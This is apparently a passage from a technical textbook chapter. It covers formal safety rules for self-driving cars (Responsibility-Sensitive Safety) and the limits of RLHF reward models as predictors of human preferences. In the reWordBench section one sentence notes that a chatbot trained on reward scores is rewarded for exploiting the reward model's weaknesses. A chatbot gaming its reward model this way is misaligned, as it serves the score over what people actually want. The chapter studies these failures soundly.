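Engineers can write down what they assume other road users won't do, such as brake harder than a stated rate, and prove that the car is safe as long as those assumptions hold. Unlike the guarantees in the last few sections, this proof doesn't depend on a predictor's past errors or on a probabilistic model of people. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed this idea into Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules with proofs.

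### The case against counting miles

RSS grew out of an argument that nobody can show a self-driving car to be safe just by driving it. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect society to demand that machines be a thousand times safer, which means one fatal accident per billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour.

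Even that distance would not be enough, because a car that averages one fatal accident per billion hours has a 37% chance of completing a billion hours without any. To be 95% confident that the rate is below the target, we would need three billion hours, or 90 billion miles, with no fatal accident. We would have to restart the count after any change to the planning software, because the change might have introduced a new fault.

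Simulated miles are cheaper than real ones, but the simulated people have to be realistic. A simulator that gives the correct accident rate for one version of the software could give the wrong rate for the next. The new version might occasionally move oddly and confuse human drivers, and the simulator may not reproduce their confusion.

Proving that the car will never be in an accident is also impossible, because a car surrounded by others on a highway can't stop them from hitting it. RSS is therefore designed to guarantee only that the car never causes an accident. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base this on the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others. Drivers couldn't drive if they allowed for everything others could physically do, so they make reasonable assumptions about the worst case, which RSS expresses as numbers.

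### The safe following distance

Two cars are driving in a single lane, one behind the other. The car ahead may brake at any moment, at up to b_max. The car behind has a response time ρ before it brakes, during which it may accelerate at up to *a*. After that it brakes at b_min or harder until it stops.

If the car behind brakes more gently than the car ahead, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both have stopped, so comparing the stopping points is enough.

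1. During the response time, the car behind travels v_r ρ + ½aρ², and its speed rises from v_r to v_r + aρ.
2. While braking, it travels a further (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min).
3. The car ahead, starting at speed v_f, travels v_f²/(2b_max) before it stops.

The safe distance is the sum of the first two minus the third, or zero if the result is negative:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

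Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. The car behind takes one second to respond, accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² during that second, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. It travels at most 81.5 metres before stopping, 21 before braking and 60.5 while braking. If the car ahead can brake at up to 8 m/s², it can stop in 25 metres, so the safe distance is 56.5 metres. If it can brake at only 6 m/s², it needs 33.3 metres to stop, and the safe distance falls to about 48.2 metres.

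When the gap becomes shorter than the safe distance, the car behind must respond as described and keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that it never hits the car ahead is by induction. It divides the drive into periods that each begin with a safe gap, and shows that no collision can occur before the next safe gap. When several cars are nearby, the software can calculate the car's permitted acceleration relative to each one and obey the strictest limit. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a machine-checked proof to confirm that no collisions occur along the lane. The proof was checked in a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions.

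The formula contains no forecast and no probability. Whether the driver ahead brakes once an hour or once a year makes no difference.

### When the car ahead brakes harder

The proof holds only while the driver ahead brakes no harder than b_max. Suppose engineers set b_max to 6 m/s² and the car behind follows at 48.2 metres, but the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s². In the worst case the rules allow, the car behind needs 8.3 metres more than it has to stop in time, and it hits the stationary car at about 8 m/s.

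A broken assumption needn't cause a crash, because the formula also makes pessimistic assumptions about the car. If the car holds its speed during the response time instead of accelerating, it stops 3 metres short. It also stops in time if it accelerates as assumed but then brakes at 4.7 m/s² instead of 4.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the following car can't know how hard the car ahead is able to brake. The car ahead will rarely brake harder than a high assumed limit, but assuming a high limit makes the following car keep a long gap. The table shows this effect at 20 metres per second, with the number of five-metre cars that could pass per hour if all kept exactly the safe distance.

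| Assumed braking limit | Safe distance | Time gap | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 48.2 m | 2.4 s | 1,354 |
| 8 m/s² | 56.5 m | 2.8 s | 1,171 |
| 10 m/s² | 61.5 m | 3.1 s | 1,083 |
| No limit | 81.5 m | 4.1 s | 832 |

With no limit, the car treats every car ahead as if it were already standing still.

The car's own braking matters more than any of these assumptions. If engineers can guarantee that it brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², the safe distance for a limit of 8 m/s² drops from 56.5 to 36.3 metres without excluding any more human behaviour.

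Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the limits, as "a set of allowed assumptions" about other road users. A forecast that nobody brakes harder than 8 m/s² is wrong as soon as somebody does, but a legal rule that drivers may rely on this limit still holds. The guarantee then means that the car behind is not to blame if it hits the braking car, but it doesn't mean that its passengers will avoid an accident.

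### Reasonably foreseeable behaviour

The engineering association IEEE's standard 2846-2022 lists the minimum assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users that developers of safety models must consider in an initial set of driving scenarios. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), the assumptions concern how vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians move, and they are meant to make the car safer without restricting it unnecessarily.

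The standard's scope excludes errors of perception and prediction, and IEEE states that the standard doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system in all scenarios. Developers find and validate their own values for the limits, with advice from a companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, so two manufacturers could consider the same assumptions and keep different distances. An amendment, 2846a-2025, has been approved, but the working group still lists it as awaiting publication.

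"Reasonably foreseeable" could refer to how often a behaviour occurs or to what one road user may fairly expect of another. These readings give different answers for the pedestrian at our kerb. If three people in ten step out, stepping out is foreseeable by frequency, even on a street where the car has the right of way and the pedestrian can fairly be expected to wait.

### A competent and careful human driver

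In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for automated driving that also use a human standard, but apply it to the car. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Bennett Jones, describes the benchmark as a "competent and careful" human driver and identifies two legal texts, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185.

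As of early December 2026, Regulation No. 185 is not in force. The United Nations (2026) sent it to member countries on 30 July, giving them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027, although UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month. The Global Technical Regulation takes effect only through national law. The *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, says that each country is expected to start its own process and may conclude that it can't incorporate the text.

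The benchmark isn't yet a formal specification, because nobody can prove or refute that a car meets it without a definition of the driver. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car manufacturers, objected to the draft because it neither defined the baseline nor explained how a manufacturer would show that its car matches it. The Alliance also objected that no system could always meet the clause requiring that its driving "shall not cause collisions", which is close to the aim of RSS.

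Regulators chose to leave this open. The rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on audits of the manufacturer's safety management, a documented safety argument and monitoring after sale, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. In May 2026, Britain proposed that manufacturers explain how they apply the benchmark, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). They could compare the car with a reference driver or define the behaviour they expect of it.

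Each way of making the careful-driver benchmark precise runs into a difficulty described earlier. If matching a careful driver means having no more fatal accidents, the claim is statistical. Showing that a system matches the average human rate would take about 90 million miles without a fatal accident, a thousandth of the distance needed for the stricter target. But careful drivers are presumably safer than average, and nobody has given their rate.

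If driving safely means doing what a careful driver would do in each situation, someone has to predict what that driver would do, and careful drivers differ. For example, raising the response time in the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) formula from 1 to 1.5 seconds lengthens the safe distance from 56.5 to 73.4 metres.

### From the whole car to its components

RSS specifies the whole car rather than its learned components. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* recommends starting this way, then looking for assumptions about the environment that are enough to prove that the car meets the requirement. The assumptions should be as weak as possible, and the car should be able to check them while it drives.

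Requirements for the components follow from the proof. Suppose a sensor reports that the car ahead is travelling at 20 metres per second when its speed is really 19. The car ahead will stop in 22.6 metres instead of 25, so the computed safe distance is 2.4 metres too short. If the sensor never overestimates by more than 1 metre per second, adding 2.4 metres at this speed restores the guarantee. The sensor's specification is therefore a limit on overestimates, since underestimates only make the gap longer than necessary. For testing components, Seshia and colleagues think an approximate specification, inferred from how the component behaves, could be enough.

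Assumptions about people are harder to check on the road. The car can measure the deceleration of the car ahead, but it can detect that a driver has exceeded 6 m/s² only when it happens. It can still respond by braking harder, which would prevent the collision in the example above but can't restore the missing 8 metres.

### Learning the limits from data

A single braking limit for all situations has to cover the most extreme one, but data can show where people brake less hard. In *Counter-example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior*, Chen, Dathathri and colleagues (2020) learned a limit on behaviour that depends on the situation. In their example, an automated car had to change lanes in front of a human driver without a collision and within a set time. With the human driver allowed to accelerate as hard as physically possible, the requirement failed, because the human could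 always speed up and block the lane.

The researchers then repeated two steps. First, a search program looked for human accelerations that made the lane change fail. Then a classifier separated these from accelerations in a large collection of real drives, while keeping every recorded acceleration possible. This produced a maximum acceleration for each combination of distance, relative speed and heading. After four rounds, the program found no more failures. It still found a crash when the researchers removed collision avoidance from the automated car, so the learned limit was not so tight that any controller would pass.

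Their theorem bounds how often a new driver will exceed the learned limit. For a classifier with ten features and a single boundary, about 1,940 independent observations are enough to be 95% confident that at most 1% of new observations exceed the limit. This is a coverage guarantee like those of conformal prediction, with the same weaknesses. It assumes independent observations from an unchanging distribution, but moments from the same drive are related, and people may behave differently around an automated car. It also applies only to single moments, so if a lane change consists of 50 moments, the driver could exceed the limit at least once in up to half of all lane changes. The search program samples possible failures at random, so failures may exist even if it finds none.

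A limit that has to hold for every driver can be very loose. *A Data-driven, Falsification-based Model of Human Driver Behavior* (Sohani, Oh and Wang, 2019) studied 556 approaches to a traffic light in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The lowest upper bound on speed that held for every driver was 25.5 m/s, on a road with a posted limit of 15.6 m/s. An automated car that needs four seconds to cross this road would have to wait for a gap of 102 metres if it assumed the learned bound, compared with 62 metres if it assumed the posted limit. Many of the learned braking limits were no tighter than the physical limit of 10 m/s².

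### Too wide or too narrow

*Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues, 2017) describes Volvo's City Safety system, which is used in ordinary cars. The system computes everywhere the car could go in the next half-second and looks for obstacles there. This works below 35 miles per hour, but at higher speeds the limits on where the car could go become so wide that the system would intervene constantly.

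Their own method searches for the smallest area that contains a chosen share of recorded trajectories. In a lane-keeping example, it may discard up to 10% of the trajectories. The area usually shrinks quickly as the first outliers are removed and slowly afterwards, which suggests where to stop. Discarding outliers makes sense for describing typical driving, but it is dangerous for a safety proof, because the proof would not cover the trajectories that stray furthest.

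Another way to narrow the limits is to use the law. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes how Althoff and colleagues compute the areas other road users could reach, leaving out any behaviour that would make those users solely responsible for an accident. The resulting areas are smaller, but they do not account for people who break the rules.

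At a kerb, both errors are severe. Suppose the car must always be able to stop for anyone who might step out, with the response time and braking used above. On a street where someone is always standing within 5 metres of its path ahead, it could drive at no more than 2 metres per second. If engineers instead assume that people at the kerb wait, the proof doesn't cover the 30% who cross. Choosing a different number can't solve this, because waiting and crossing are different actions rather than degrees of the same one. Engineers could compromise by assuming that nobody steps out when the car is very close, but this assumption would fail for children who sometimes do so.

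To claim less than one fatal accident per billion hours, engineers still need to know how often people exceed the limits, and rare events take just as long to observe in people as in cars. The proof helps in two ways. Most violations would not end in a fatal accident, so people can exceed the limits more often than once per billion hours without the car missing its target. The data about people can also remain valid when the planning software changes, unless the new software drives in a way that provokes them to exceed the limits.

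### What remains for the predictor

RSS doesn't prescribe how the car chooses among permitted actions, so a learned predictor can help. If it forecasts that the car ahead will slow for a junction, the software can ease off early to avoid hard braking later. A wrong forecast makes the ride less comfortable but doesn't affect the safety proof.

RSS itself uses a forecast in one place. When another driver breaks the rules, the car must try to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. To decide whether a manoeuvre would work, RSS assumes that the other vehicle keeps its current acceleration until it stops. A learned predictor would probably do better when the other driver is about to correct a mistake. The rules would then need a requirement for the predictor, because otherwise an unsafe manoeuvre could satisfy them on the basis of a bad forecast.

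A predictor can also supply the limits, as in the lane-change study, and then the proof depends on it. It doesn't need to forecast what the driver will do, only a value that the driver won't exceed. If b̂(x) is the braking limit it outputs in situation x, the requirement is

P(braking > b̂(x)) ≤ δ

for a small δ. Marginal coverage would allow the failures to concentrate in the situations where people brake hardest, so the proof needs this to hold within each kind of situation. Bennett Jones reports that the UN rules exclude systems that modify themselves by learning in real time, which would probably prevent such a predictor from updating its limits on the road.

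When a pedestrian is at the kerb, the simplest safe arrangement is to let the predictor make the car more cautious than the rules require, but never less. The car could slow down early if the predicted probability of the pedestrian stepping out were 0.3, but it could not exceed the speed the rules permit even if that probability were zero.

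## A reward model as a predictor of human preferences

Companies that train chatbots show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. A reward model learns to predict these choices. It takes a prompt and one answer and outputs a score, which should be higher for answers people prefer. Developers use the scores to compare chatbots and to train them. Training a chatbot with these scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

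Each vote is a recorded outcome, like a single crossing. No two moments at a kerb are identical, but any number of people, called raters, can judge exactly the same pair of answers. Researchers could therefore measure the reaction distribution directly by collecting many votes on each pair, although most datasets have too few.

### From votes to scores

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts two scores into a probability. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B, and g is the gap r(A) − r(B), then

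P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1/(1 + e^(−g))

The formula's probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. Training adjusts the network to maximise the average logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the raters' actual choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this the most common way to use people's choices to estimate what they value.

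Suppose 70% of raters prefer A. The average logarithm is highest when the formula's probability is also 0.7, which requires a gap of

g = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85

This is the strictly proper logarithmic score again. If every rater prefers A, a larger gap always fits better, so the best gap is infinite. The same is true of a pair with only one vote, considered alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a penalty on large scores in their theoretical analysis.

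The formula also links its predictions for different pairs. If 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the gaps add up to 1.69, so the formula predicts that 84% prefer A to C, though people's actual preferences need not follow this rule.

### The ceiling on accuracy

A predictor that always chooses A matches 70% of single votes on this pair, and no predictor can do better. The highest possible accuracy depends on what counts as the right answer. If it is the majority vote of a group, choosing A is right 78% of the time for a group of three and almost always for a very large group.

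Two raters agree on this pair only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so agreement between raters understates the ceiling. If two raters agree on a fraction *a* of the pairs in a dataset, the ceiling for single votes lies between *a* and ½(1 + √(2*a* − 1)). The ceiling equals *a* if raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and it reaches the upper limit if every pair has the same split.

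People sometimes give different answers to the same question. If raters changed their answers as often as King and Jenke's survey respondents, a quarter of whom did so, the formula would give a ceiling of at most 85%, even for a predictor given each rater's identity. This is only a rough guide, because answering survey questions differs from rating chatbot answers.

*DualEval* (2026) measured the accuracy of two reward models, one proprietary and one public, on the same pairs, all of which had a clear human winner.

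| Domain | Pairs | Proprietary model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Generic | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

Rater disagreement can't explain the public model's low scores, because the proprietary model did better on the same votes. But these figures don't show whether the proprietary model's 74% is poor or close to the best possible. If raters split 75 to 25 on every generic pair, no model could be expected to score above 75%. If raters are nearly unanimous, the model gets about a quarter of the pairs wrong, and disagreement explains few of those errors.

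*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested four model judges, which are language models that read both answers and choose one. All four were open models from 2024 with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They matched human choices on 74% to 78% of pairs in MT-Bench and 77% to 81% in Chatbot Arena, two collections of human votes on chatbot answers. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, they scored 81% to 89%. Newer judges would probably do better, but they can't exceed the ceiling.

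*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports 90.9% on RewardBench, and some reward models exceed 95%. These figures are consistent with the lower ones for Chatbot Arena because RewardBench includes mathematics problems in which one answer is right and the other wrong, so opinion hardly matters. A specification requiring 95% accuracy may be reasonable for RewardBench but impossible to meet on single votes about style.

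### Rewriting the text without changing its meaning

A robustness specification for a path predictor can limit how far each coordinate moves. Text has no such natural distance, since changing a single word, such as "two" to "ten", can change the whole task. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) instead requires a reward model's preference between two answers to stay the same when a rewrite preserves the meaning, or at least the correct ranking.

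They applied 28 kinds of rewrite to the examples in RewardBench, though not every rewrite suits every example. Some follow templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others imitate ordinary noise, including typing errors, machine paraphrases and repeated translation into Spanish and back. A third group applies to particular subjects. One rewrite shortens the variable names in Python code, and another swaps the layouts of the right and wrong answers to mathematics problems.

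All ten of the leading reward models tested were sensitive to the rewrites. In one case, swapping the layouts of right and wrong mathematical answers reduced accuracy from over 95% to 73%. In RewardBench the right answer always appeared in a box and the wrong one under a heading, so the model had apparently learned to favour the box. Some rewrites pushed accuracy below 50%, which is worse than guessing. The most accurate of the seven models that output scores lost first place under 18 of the 28 rewrites.

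The researchers also trained their own reward model with a penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. The table compares it with a model trained without the penalty, before and after the rewrites.

| Type of prompt | Standard model | Model with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
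| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The drop in accuracy was smaller with the penalty in every category, even though most of the rewrites were quite unlike paraphrases. But on safety prompts the model with the penalty was less accurate both before and after the rewrites, so its smaller drop there was not an improvement.

These results count violations but don't certify any model. A model that passed all 28 tests could still fail on another rewrite, and Wu and colleagues expect attacks designed for a particular model to do more damage. Such weaknesses matter more when a chatbot is trained to maximise the reward model's scores, because training rewards the chatbot for exploiting them.

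### Who decides that the meaning is unchanged?

For the LEGO classifier, a human expert judged whether a perturbed motion kept its meaning. In reWordBench, a language model writes the paraphrases, and a second network checks that translated, transcribed or shortened text is similar enough to the original. Wu and colleagues checked a small number of examples by hand and acknowledge that they cannot strictly guarantee that the meaning stays the same.

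In one of their own examples, the prompt is "Name two animal species that live in the ocean." The better answer names a dolphin and a shark, and the worse one names three kinds of animal. One of the rewrites deletes a random word from the prompt. If that word is "two", the answer with three animals no longer breaks the instruction, and a rater could sensibly prefer it. A reward model that changed its ranking would then be right, but the benchmark would count the change as an error. This is a false adversary, like the hand movements that turned into a different action.

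Style causes a similar problem. Quotation marks around an answer don't change its meaning, but they may make it look worse. Wu and colleagues therefore add them to both answers and check only whether the ranking changes. In another test, they add the comment "# bad" to every line of the better program and "# good" to every line of the worse one. The comments don't affect how either program runs, but some raters might reasonably object to having "# bad" on every line.

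Mathematics is the easiest case, because a computer can prove that 1/2 and 0.5 are equal, but programs that check answers still often reject correct ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review an audit in which four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites mathematically identical to the reference answer.

For matters of taste, the only direct test is to ask raters again after the rewrite and compare the shares who prefer each response. Preserving the ranking would be the wrong requirement. The ranking flips if the share preferring A falls from 51% to 49%, although almost nobody has changed their mind, yet it stays the same if the share falls from 95% to 55%. A better specification would limit the change in the predicted probability to the change in the raters' share, plus a small tolerance. It would also catch some rewrites in reWordBench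 that hardly affected accuracy but changed the scores a lot.

### Calibrated to votes or to correct answers

A reward model trained on votes should score two answers 0.85 apart when voters split 70/30 between them. But many calibration tests compare the predicted probability with how often the higher-scoring answer is correct.

The two aims can conflict. Suppose a prompt has one correct answer and three wrong ones, and 70% of raters prefer the correct answer to each wrong one. A model calibrated to the votes scores the correct answer 0.85 above the others. Extending the Bradley–Terry formula to four answers gives the correct answer a probability of 2.33/(2.33 + 3), or 44%, of being the best. If the correct answer always scores highest in such cases, the model is right every time but appears badly under-confident.

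*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) used this extended formula to test the reward models listed on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has four candidate answers. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect, and it was weakest for mathematics and for following exact instructions. The researchers suggest that a model's confidence tracks correctness less well in these categories because small errors ruin an answer.

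Reward models can achieve low calibration errors. The reward model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* had an error of 5.2% on RewardBench, compared with 26.7% for the baseline. *WildReward* (2026) reports an error below 3% on another benchmark after replacing the gap g in the formula with ag + b and fitting a and b to half of the test data. But this correction could produce a low error even if the gaps contained no information. If the model was right 70% of the time, the best fit would then set a to zero and give every pair a confidence of 70%, which is perfectly calibrated, like the forecast of 0.3 for everybody at the kerb.

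In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained model judges to predict vote shares by stating the probability that a rater would prefer the second answer. They rewarded the judges with the Brier score, which is strictly proper, so one vote per pair is enough for training in principle. With 50,000 votes in total, training on 50,000 pairs with one vote each worked better than training on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each, though the training methods also differed.

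The best judge had a mean squared error of 0.076 against the shares in ten votes. The square root is 0.28, so a typical forecast was off by 28 percentage points. Random variation in the ten votes accounts for at most 0.025 of the squared error, so the remaining error is at least 23 points. This judge predicted the shares better than any of the alternatives, but its calibration error was 8.8%, slightly higher than the 8.3% from a simple rescaling of the untrained judge.

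Also, the "raters" in this experiment were Google's Gemini model playing randomly chosen characters, not people. In a separate test with three human raters per pair, the trained judge agreed with the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. That test didn't check the predicted shares.

### Judges that may decline to answer

Conformal methods offer a way around the accuracy ceiling, which is to let the judge abstain from difficult pairs. In the method of Badshah and colleagues, the judge sees each pair in both orders, and the program averages the two probabilities. It accepts the verdict only if the average is far enough from one half. To limit errors to a share α of the accepted verdicts, it chooses the least demanding threshold for which

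errors ≤ α × accepted verdicts − 1

on a calibration set with human votes. With α at 10% and 246 accepted verdicts, at most 23 may be wrong. The theorem requires exchangeability and covers judges of any quality, since a poor one simply abstains more often.

With the error limit at 10%, the weakest of the four judges gave a verdict on 25% of MT-Bench pairs and the strongest on 54%. Their error rates averaged just under 10%, as intended. With the limit at 5%, the same two judges gave verdicts on only 2% and 7% of pairs. When raters split 70/30 on a pair, any verdict has at least a 30% chance of contradicting the next rater, so a judge must abstain on most of these pairs to meet a strict limit, though not on all of them. If a third of the accepted pairs split 70/30 and raters are unanimous on the rest, the average error can still be exactly 10%.

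*Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) sets a 10% limit on wrong verdicts as a share of all pairs, including those on which the judge abstains. On a set of emotional-support conversations, a panel of three copies of the same judge gave a verdict on 97% of pairs and was wrong on 9.8% of all pairs. On ordinary social chat, it gave a verdict on 49.5% of pairs and was wrong on 9.7% of all pairs. Both results meet the limit, but nearly one in five of the panel's verdicts on social chat was wrong.

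Their experiments also show that guarantees for individual judges don't carry over to a majority vote among them. When the researchers set a threshold for each of three different judges separately, the vote's error rose to between 11.8% and 15.4%. Setting the thresholds for the vote as a whole restored the guarantee.

Both studies leave out ties, the pairs for which people expressed no preference. Ties can't be removed this way in use, because nobody knows in advance which pairs people would call ties. The new cases are therefore not exchangeable with the calibration data, and it is unclear whether predicting a preference for a tied pair counts as an error.

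Other methods put an interval around a score. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) does this for model judges' ratings of summaries and reasoning, with a target coverage of 90%, and treats a wide interval as a warning. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) builds intervals around rewards and proves marginal coverage under exchangeability. Its result for conditional coverage also assumes that each answer's reward distribution has a single peak, which is doubtful when one group loves an answer and another hates it.

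Votes create a further difficulty, because nobody observes a person's score for an answer. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) constructs sets that contain these unobserved scores, measured relative to one another, with a guaranteed probability. This guarantee holds if the Bradley–Terry formula or a similar one correctly describes how people vote. If it doesn't, there may be no true scores for the sets to contain.

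### What one score hides

A 70/30 split may mean that every rater chooses A 70% of the time, or that 70% of raters always choose A and the rest always choose B. The reward gap is 0.85 in both cases. As with the pedestrians who always or never cross, we would need at least two votes from the same person to tell these cases apart.

Better pairwise forecasts wouldn't reveal it either. Thies and colleagues give an example in which all six rankings of three answers are equally common. A model could assign a probability of one third to each of two opposite rankings and one twelfth to each of the other four. It would still correctly predict a 50/50 split on every pair, but it would wrongly imply that the population has two large opposing camps.

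Firm disagreement matters because votes don't measure how much each person gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for students from poorer families. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to each of the 20% who need it and −1 point to everyone else. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. Yet 80% vote against including it, and the reward model learns to score a response with the information 1.39 lower than one without it.

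The researchers use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the votes but is missing from the model's input, which in this case is the student's income. They prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also prove that if every pair is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry training instead ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

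A reward model that gives each answer a single score can reverse a majority preference. Suppose that 60% of raters rank three answers A-B-C and the other 40% rank them B-C-A. On average, B wins 70% of its comparisons, A wins 60% and C wins 20%. The best-fitting scores put B about 0.3 above A, so the model predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when in fact 60% prefer A. The error arises because B's wins over C raise B's score, which also changes the prediction for B against A.

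### A distribution of scores for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the model outputs a range of possible scores for each answer. In one version the scores follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. In the other version, the model gives a probability to each of several fixed score levels.

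The researchers tested the method on a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters had been asked to choose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The reward model's input didn't show which instruction applied. With the Gaussian version, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores when the researchers trained on the helpfulness data alone, 77% with the harmlessness data alone, and 53% with the combined data. The lower figure for the combined data correctly indicated that the input lacked relevant information.

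The spread can also make decisions more cautious. The researchers collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data did so 25% of the time. The second version of the new method did so 32% of the time when they compared average scores, but 13% when they compared scores near the bottom of each range (the 1% quantile). Accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, two points below the ordinary model's.

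A wide range of scores still doesn't explain a 70/30 split. The formula gives 70% when the means differ by 0.52 and the combined spread is 1, and also when they differ by 5.2 and the spread is 10. Comparisons with other answers can help tell these cases apart, but the spread could still come from wavering, firm disagreement or both. The model also treats the scores of A and B as independent, so it can't represent a group of people who like A because they dislike B.

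*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses several reward models and requires the share of models that score one answer above another to match the share of raters who prefer that answer. If 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, seven out of ten models should score A higher. This preserves the minority's view, although the ten models aren't enough to tell whether that view belongs to a stable group of raters.

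### Rationality axioms and three raters

Economists have their own conditions for when a single score can represent preferences. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, published in 1944, requires preferences between lotteries to satisfy four axioms. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. For example, a chatbot that gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time is a lottery.

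- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person considers at least one of them at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Continuity: if q lies between a better lottery p and a worse one r, some mixtures of p and r are better than q and others are worse.
- Independence: if p is better than q, mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion doesn't reverse the preference.

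If all four axioms hold, we can score every outcome so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected score. In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Jingyuan Li (2025) wrote the axioms and the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. This makes the axioms exact properties that one can try to prove for a given system. Li hopes this will help developers build AI systems that provably follow principles of rational choice.

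As a specification for a reward model, however, the axioms rule nothing out. Suppose we rank lotteries by the expected score the model gives them. Any two expected scores can be compared, and their order is transitive. Independence holds because mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, with positive weight α on the originals, multiplies the difference between their expected scores by α, which preserves their order. Continuity holds because the expected score of a mixture changes smoothly with its proportions. Even a model that assigned scores at random would satisfy the axioms. They are a test only for a judge that compares answers directly, since it might rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

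People can do the same as a group. Suppose that three raters rank three answers as follows:

- First rater: A, B, C
- Second rater: B, C, A
- Third rater: C, A, B

Each of the three raters has a transitive ranking, but their majority preferences form a cycle. The first and third raters prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A, so each comparison has a two-thirds majority. To reproduce these majorities, a reward model would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible.

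Bradley–Terry training gives all three answers the same score because each wins half of its comparisons. The model then predicts a 50/50 split on every pair, when the true split is 67/33. More votes from these raters wouldn't help. We could prove in Lean that the model satisfies all four axioms, but its predictions would still be wrong on every pair.

The Gaussian version of distributional preference learning fails here as well, because it predicts a majority for A over B only when A has the higher mean. A judge that predicts the share for each pair separately could get all three pairs right. Three reward models, each trained on one rater's votes, could also get them right.

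Even a single person's preferences may not satisfy the axioms. Li points out that people sometimes can't decide between two options, and that experiments such as the Allais paradox have found violations of independence.

### A description or a standard

A developer may want a reward model to set a standard for good answers rather than describe the raters, using their votes only as evidence. Consistency would then be an advantage, because a chatbot has to give some answer even when the raters' majority preferences form a cycle. Scoring A, B and C equally may be fair to three people who disagree symmetrically. The developer may also want accurate answers to score above flattering ones, even if most raters enjoy the flattery.

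The driving rules in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) similarly treat a braking limit as something drivers may rely on, rather than as a forecast. Gupta and Joshi also define errors in automatic checkers relative to the reward the designer intends, and point out that this is already a choice. If the designer cares about valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through faulty steps should not receive the reward.

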